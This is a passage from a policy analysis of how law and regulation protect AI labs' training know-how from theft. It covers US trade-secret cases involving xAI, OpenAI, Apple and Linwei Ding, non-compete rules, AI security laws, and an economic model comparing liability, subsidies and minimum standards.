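American companies can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The company must show that its information is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily work it out, and that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. It must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the information improperly, and knew or had reason to know this. A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and to pay damages, which can triple if the theft was wilful and malicious.

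The Act allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a rival may legally work out a training method by studying a product. The law is less clear on distillation. A customer may normally study what it has bought, but the Act treats misrepresentation as improper, and a lab could argue that opening thousands of accounts under false names is misrepresentation.

#### The reward for taking precautions

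A lab that neglects security can lose its legal rights as well as its secret. Courts expect reasonable precautions, not perfect protection. In a 1970 case, photographers took pictures of a half-built DuPont chemical plant from an aeroplane, and the court refused to require DuPont to put a roof over the construction site. In a 1991 case about drawings of printing-press parts, Judge Richard Posner judged reasonableness by weighing the cost of a precaution against its benefit.

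The effect on spending depends on how much security courts require. In the earlier example, a lab does best to spend $61 million on protecting a secret worth $1 billion. Suppose the lab could on average recover a fifth of its loss through the courts after a leak, but only if it had taken reasonable measures. If courts accepted $20 million worth of security as reasonable, the lab would spend $53 million, because it would have less to lose. A lenient test can therefore slightly reduce security. If courts required $80 million worth, the lab would spend exactly that to keep its rights. It would meet any standard up to about $92 million, but above that it would give up on legal protection and spend $61 million again.

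The law also rewards particular kinds of spending. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, advise AI companies to restrict access, monitor employees who seem about to leave, check the logs when they go and ask them for sworn statements that they have kept nothing. Most of these steps make theft harder and also produce evidence for a lawsuit. The lawyers also advise companies that hire from competitors to have new employees confirm that they have brought no confidential material. A lab therefore has a legal reason to keep out competitors' confidential know-how as well as to protect its own.

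#### What belongs to the employee

An employer can own a secret recipe but not an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. This distinction is easy to apply to a file of settings but hard to apply to a researcher's judgement. Someone who has watched several large training runs fail may sense which experiments are worth trying. A rival may hire them mainly for that sense, and no court order could remove it.

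Companies also tend to claim too much as trade secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, warns that a court may throw out a claim if the company doesn't separate its real secrets from what people in the field already know. In AI, what people in the field know changes quickly, so a technique that was secret when a researcher resigned may be published by the time of the trial.

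### xAI v. OpenAI

The clearest test of the law on researchers who change labs is the lawsuit Elon Musk's xAI brought against OpenAI, which ended badly for xAI. xAI sued in September 2025, after eight of its engineers and executives had moved to OpenAI within a few months. It alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had copied its source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers.

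Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. The employees had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over an encrypted messaging app and downloaded files while negotiating their offers. Lin did not think this was enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged them. xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received or used the files.

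In some American states, xAI could have argued that former employees doing similar work for a competitor would inevitably use its secrets. California rejects this doctrine, known as inevitable disclosure, because it would prevent people from changing jobs. A company there has to show that the defendant actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

xAI's second attempt concentrated on what OpenAI had asked Li during the hiring process. In June 2026 Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin regarded questions about past projects as a routine part of hiring and thought that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's earlier work. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against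 OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reported.

Lin also found that xAI had alleged, at most, that OpenAI passively received information, which does not break the Act. If the appeals court agrees, a lab can learn a lot in ordinary interviews with little legal risk, as long as it doesn't ask for secrets or knowingly use them.

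xAI had weakened its own case by acting quickly. Early on, it won a temporary order that kept Li from starting at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files, and OpenAI withdrew the job offer. This probably protected the secrets, but it also meant that Li never worked at OpenAI, so xAI could not argue that OpenAI had profited from Li's work there.

#### How a lab could prove use

Even a lab with a better case would struggle to prove that a rival had used its know-how, although courts accept indirect evidence. In a dispute between the self-driving car makers WeRide and AllRide, a judge granted WeRide an early injunction partly because AllRide had shown advanced driving skills only ten weeks after one of AllRide's founders left WeRide. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place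 as WeRide, where WeRide's code needed it.

A rival's speed is weaker evidence of theft in AI, because several strong labs often reach similar results within months of one another. If a rival matched a new model ten weeks after hiring one of its developers, it might already have been close. Beck Reed Riden also points out that even the developers of large models don't fully understand how they work, so nobody can easily trace an ability back to a stolen file. But a stolen training recipe would still leave traces in the rival's code, experiment records and messages. The owner can usually see those records only after a court has let the case proceed.

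Copied mistakes can be better evidence. In a case brought by the software company Autodesk, a competitor's product contained the same odd bugs as Autodesk's, which suggested wholesale copying. A lab could create this kind of evidence by planting slightly different false details in each copy of a secret, as RAND recommends at its fourth security level. But a planted error helps only if the thief copies the text rather than explaining the idea from memory.

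### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple's case against OpenAI has gone further, though it concerns consumer devices rather than AI training methods. Apple filed its complaint on 10 July against OpenAI, OpenAI's device company io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu (Apple, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Apple accuses Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, of encouraging applicants to share secrets and bring Apple parts to interviews. Apple accuses Liu of downloading dozens of confidential hardware files. In August, Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

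OpenAI denies the claims in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), saying it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets, and has asked the court to dismiss the case. OpenAI, in turn, accuses a former employee of forwarding over a hundred secret files on a forthcoming device to private accounts before returning to Apple, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Apple replied that it had found nothing to support this.

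At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said an injunction against using Apple's information was "highly likely", but called Apple's request to search all the relevant devices and file stores a "huge ask". Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, reported the same day that OpenAI had voluntarily promised not to use the disputed secrets while the case continued. Two weeks later, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026), the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over more details of its recruitment and its employees' use of devices. Neither side had won by then, and the main allegations were still unproven.

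Unlike xAI, Apple alleges that people already inside OpenAI organised the collection of secrets, which matters more than the number of employees who moved. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) describes an order that, before the main disclosure stage of the case, gave Apple OpenAI's interview guides, copies of devices that the defendants had already collected, and some private messages. Davila refused to give Apple all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries at that stage.

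That refusal reflects a risk in any such lawsuit between competitors. A lab that sues may see its rival's research, and it may have to describe its own secrets in detail to prove they exist. Courts can limit who sees the documents, often to outside lawyers and experts. But a lab whose secret is a one-sentence training trick may reasonably decide that explaining it to even a few strangers is too risky.

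### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors can act when an individual steals files, and they don't need to show that a rival used them. Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, the systems that link them and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding was meanwhile setting up an AI company in China and told potential investors that it could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

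In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions, but the seven theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's view that the evidence only suggested Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government".

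Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). That is very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a good training or hardware secret may be worth. The risk of prison and a ruined career probably deters most engineers anyway, but it won't deter someone who expects to be abroad before anyone notices the theft.

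Criminal law also has trouble reaching foreign organisations. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, and three subsidiaries. Government hackers who stay in their own country are even harder for American courts to reach.

### Should labs be able to stop researchers from joining rivals?

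A non-compete clause bans an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. The former employer does not have to prove what the employee disclosed, because taking the job is itself a breach. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI research are based, has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them across the United States, but a court in Texas struck down the rule and the agency later stopped defending it.

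Ronald Gilson's *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) argued that California's ban on non-competes helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook the technology companies along Route 128 near Boston. Engineers in California could move freely and took useful knowledge with them, while Massachusetts enforced non-competes. Each company would like to keep its own staff and hire everyone else's, but if all of them can restrict their staff, they all lose the benefit of one another's discoveries. On this view, the ban gives researchers a freedom to change employers that no company would grant on its own.

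Later studies support parts of the argument:

- Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that college-educated men in California's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters in other states. Outside that industry, Californians moved no more than other people, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.
- Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used an accident. In 1985 Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently without meaning to. Inventors there then changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states, especially if they had narrow technical skills.
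- Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that a typical tightening of a state's rules reduced patenting by 16–19% over the next ten years.

Some evidence counts against a ban. In *Do Non-Competition Agreements Lead Firms to Pursue Risky R&D Projects?* (2014), Raffaele Conti found that companies did riskier research where the law let them keep their staff. That fits the earlier example of a lab that drops a project because it expects the result to leak. Patents are also an awkward measure for AI, since labs keep their best training methods secret. A study that counts patents would miss both secret discoveries and those that labs never attempted.

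#### Paid leave and notice periods

Other places allow a limited delay. Massachusetts caps most non-competes at a year and requires the employer to pay at least half the person's salary or provide something else they both agree on. China allows up to two years with compensation. British employers often use garden leave, in which someone who has resigned stays on the payroll but does no work. In April 2025, *Business Insider* reported that Google DeepMind had bound some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them.

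Even a short delay can reduce the value of what a researcher remembers. In the earlier illustration, methods eight months ahead of a rival's would save the rival up to $500 million on a $1 billion training run. If the researcher spends six months on leave before joining the rival, and the rival keeps improving at the usual pace, the lead shrinks to two months and the saving to about $160 million. Paying a researcher who earns $10 million a year for those six months would cost the lab $5 million.

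The delay best protects secrets that go out of date quickly and does little to protect judgement and experience. It also deprives society of the researcher's work, a loss that doesn't appear in the lab's accounts. A lab that keeps departing staff from joining competitors for six months will wait just as long for the people it hires if its competitors do the same. This wait matters more to a follower that relies on hiring than to a leader.

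### What AI laws require on security

Three recent sets of rules require or encourage developers to secure their most capable models. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses them. The EU's code of practice (2025) sets out one way to comply. California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Lawmakers agreed to bring the RAISE Act close to the Californian law.

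| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Name the attackers its defences should stop, including insiders, and put adequate defences in place | Publish and follow a framework that describes its security practices | Much the same as in California |
| What the security rules protect | Mainly unreleased weights and the systems that hold them | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights |
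| Required RAND level | None | None | None |
| Does it cover know-how? | Only indirectly | No | No |

The EU comes closest to covering know-how. The preamble to the AI Act mentions securing algorithms and datasets as well as weights, and the code's general measures, such as background checks and protection against insiders, would make some know-how harder to steal. But the code is meant to keep systemic risks acceptable, and a developer could argue that a stolen training recipe harms nobody until another company has spent months using it.

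The code also exempts a model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. That makes sense for weights, because a thief could download the better model instead. It makes less sense for know-how, because a small lab might discover a much more efficient training method and test it on a weak model, which would be exempt even though the method was valuable.

SB 53 relies more on publicity than on a required level of protection. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own published framework, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, but the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the theft of a training method doesn't count at all. A reporting rule that covered know-how would help show how often labs lose it,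 though labs could report only the thefts they notice.

### Three ways to make a lab spend more

None of these laws makes a lab consider what a leak of know-how could cost other people. The earlier example shows how a government might change that. In the example, a leak costs the lab *L* = $1 billion and outsiders *H* = $3 billion, and nobody outside the lab gains from it. The lab serves its own interests best by spending $61 million on security, but society would be best off if it spent $131 million.

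#### Liability and subsidies

Suppose that after a leak the lab has to pay damages *D*, and that the government refunds a share *s* of its security spending. As before, *z* is the spending and *S*(*z*) is the chance of a leak. The lab chooses *z* to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

(1 − *s*)*z* + *S*(*z*) × (*L* + *D*)

The best choice is the one at which the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly what that dollar cost the lab. This gives

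−*S*′(*z*) = (1 − *s*)/(*L* + *D*)

In $ millions, the right-hand side is 1/1,000 if there is no policy. If the lab is liable for the full $3 billion, it is 1/4,000. If the government instead pays 75% of the security bill, it is 0.25/1,000, which is also 1/4,000. The two policies therefore lead to the same spending:

*z* = [√(0.05 × 4,000) − 1]/0.1 ≈ 131

In general, the subsidy should equal the outsiders' share of the total harm, *H*/(*L* + *H*), which is three-quarters here. A regulator could also require $131 million worth of security. All three policies reduce the chance of a leak from 7.1% to 3.5%, but they differ greatly in who pays.

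| Policy | Security spending ($ millions) | Lab's total expected cost ($ millions) | Cost to taxpayers ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 131 | 0 |
| Liability for outside harm | 131 | 273 | 0 |
| 75% subsidy | 131 | 68 | 99 |
| Minimum standard | 131 | 167 | 0, apart from inspections |

These costs affect which research a lab does. The project described earlier cost $850 million and would earn $1 billion if the discovery stayed secret. The lab expects a profit of $19 million with no policy and $82 million with the subsidy. It expects to lose $17 million under a minimum standard and $123 million under liability, so it would drop the project under either policy. If nobody outside the lab benefits, dropping it is the right decision, because the expected harm to others is larger than the profit. If customers would gain $200 million from the product, the project would be worth doing,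 and liability would wrongly stop it, because a court would make the lab pay for the damage it caused but would not credit it for benefits to other people.

#### When nobody detects the theft

Liability works only if someone discovers the leak, traces it to the lab and proves that it caused harm. Each step is difficult when know-how is stolen. An intruder may copy messages without leaving evidence, several labs may hold the same secret, and the damage may come a year later from a model that combines the stolen method with many others.

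| Share of leaks for which the lab has to pay | Lab's best spending ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| None | 61 |
| One in five | 79 |
| Half | 102 |
| All | 131 |

Courts could in theory correct for this by multiplying damages. If only one leak in five led to a successful claim, the lab would pay $15 billion each time instead of $3 billion. A lab facing damages that large might prefer not to look for intruders, since it can't admit to a leak it hasn't found. Lower damages for labs that report a theft promptly and heavy penalties for concealment would both reduce this temptation.

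#### When the lab cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a lab is worth $2 billion, half of which depends on its secret. After a leak, it has only $1 billion left to pay victims, even if a court awards them $3 billion. It therefore behaves as if the total loss were $2 billion rather than $4 billion, and spends $90 million on security. A very large lab could pay the $3 billion, but none could pay for a severe catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

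Friedman proposes that when a lab causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier labs should cover the rest, with riskier labs paying larger shares. American states do something similar when an insurer fails. The proposal covers AI disasters in general, but it would give labs a reason to care about one another's security. If a leak did $3 billion of harm and the responsible lab could pay only $1 billion, three competitors with equal shares would each owe about $667 million. Reducing the chance of that leak by one percentage point would be worth nearly $7 million to each of them.

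A lab might take more risks if others will pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company use up its own money first. That keeps its incentive to be careful from weakening but doesn't directly strengthen it, so the benefit has to come from pressure by the other labs. They would need to inspect a competitor's defences closely, which could expose know-how. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme does nothing if courts rarely find companies liable. That is probably the bigger obstacle for leaked know-how.

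#### When nobody can verify the spending

A subsidy avoids these problems because the government pays before anything goes wrong. But the government has to decide what counts as security. New servers, legal advice and a staff identity system may all have some security purpose, and a lab that gets back 75 cents in the dollar has an incentive to label them as security. The government would also pay for security that the lab would have bought anyway. In the example, about $46 million of the government's $99 million goes toward the $61 million that the lab would have spent without a subsidy.

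A subsidy also doesn't cover costs that the lab is never billed for, such as delayed research. In an earlier version of the example, every dollar of security spending cost the lab another two dollars in delayed research, and the lab spent only $31 million. If the delay costs society the same amount, the best level of spending is $72 million. Liability would still achieve that level, but a 75% subsidy would raise spending only to $37 million, and refunding the entire bill only to $40 million. Public money could therefore pay for encryption and guards, but it would do much less to make compartmentalisation attractive.

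Subsidies look much better for large, visible items. In another version of the example, the lab needed an isolated research facility before further measures did any good. If the facility cost $400 million, the lab would build nothing and accept a 50% risk of a leak. A $32 million grant would make building it worthwhile. The lab would then add its usual $61 million of security, and the expected harm to outsiders would fall from $1.5 billion to about $212 million. It is also easier for an inspector to check that a building exists than to judge whether a software contract was really for security.

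#### Minimum standards

A security standard can work even when no one can prove a theft or the lab couldn't pay for the damage. It also removes most of the disadvantage of tightening security first, since every competitor has to accept the same delay. But the regulator has to know what to require. A spending requirement would reward waste, and a list of required controls may be out of date within a year or two. Friedman calls this the pacing problem and gives the example of a rule that covers only models above a certain size, which would miss smaller models that became dangerous later.

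A strict rule may also drive companies out of the market. In Tsoy's economic model of companies that build products on a shared AI model, a minimum safety requirement raised investment in preventing failures, but a strict one lowered profits and could lead the AI model's developer to leave. Tsoy's analysis doesn't include theft, but the same could happen to a start-up that had to match the security of a trillion-dollar company.

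A regulator could reduce these problems for know-how by requiring defences that stop a named class of attacker and by hiring testers to check them. It could start with measures that cost little and slow research only slightly, such as RAND's first two levels, and demand more only for know-how that could do serious harm if it leaked. Labs would have to tell the regulator which secrets those were. An agency that kept a list of every lab's most dangerous secrets would be a very attractive target, so it would be safer for inspectors to read each lab's list on the lab's premises.

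### What only governments can provide

A government can also help labs directly with information and powers that companies don't have. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an article in the American national security publication *The Cipher Brief*, proposes several measures. Intelligence agencies would look for foreign operations against AI developers and warn the companies, through classified briefings where necessary. Security agencies would publish and update voluntary guidance. The president would name AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector, with one federal agency responsible for helping it. That help would follow the example of an Energy Department programme that supports electricity companies.

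These proposals concern the theft of unreleased models, but warning a lab that a particular group is attacking its messaging system would protect know-how just as well. If such help doubled the productivity of the lab's security spending, the lab would cut that spending to $45 million, as in the earlier example of shared threat information. Its total expected cost would fall by $36 million and the expected harm to outsiders by $62 million. Intelligence about one attacker can also help several labs, so the cost per lab could be low.

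However, the lab would still spend less than the $95 million that is best for society in this case. Intelligence agencies may also hold back their best information to protect their sources, or deliver it too late. They can warn only about attackers they are watching, which excludes an American competitor that hires away a research team.

Governments could help most with vetting. An American company can normally get an employee a security clearance only if the person needs access to classified government information, so a lab can't use the system just to protect its own training methods. There is a precedent for a more limited check in nuclear power, where federal law requires FBI criminal record checks for people with unescorted access to plants. Most of these people work for private companies and handle no classified material.

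A similar scheme for AI could cover the few people with access to a lab's most dangerous secrets. Record checks would catch someone with a relevant past but not an honest researcher who is later bribed, threatened or offered a better job. They would also be less reliable for people who grew up abroad, because American records contain little about them.
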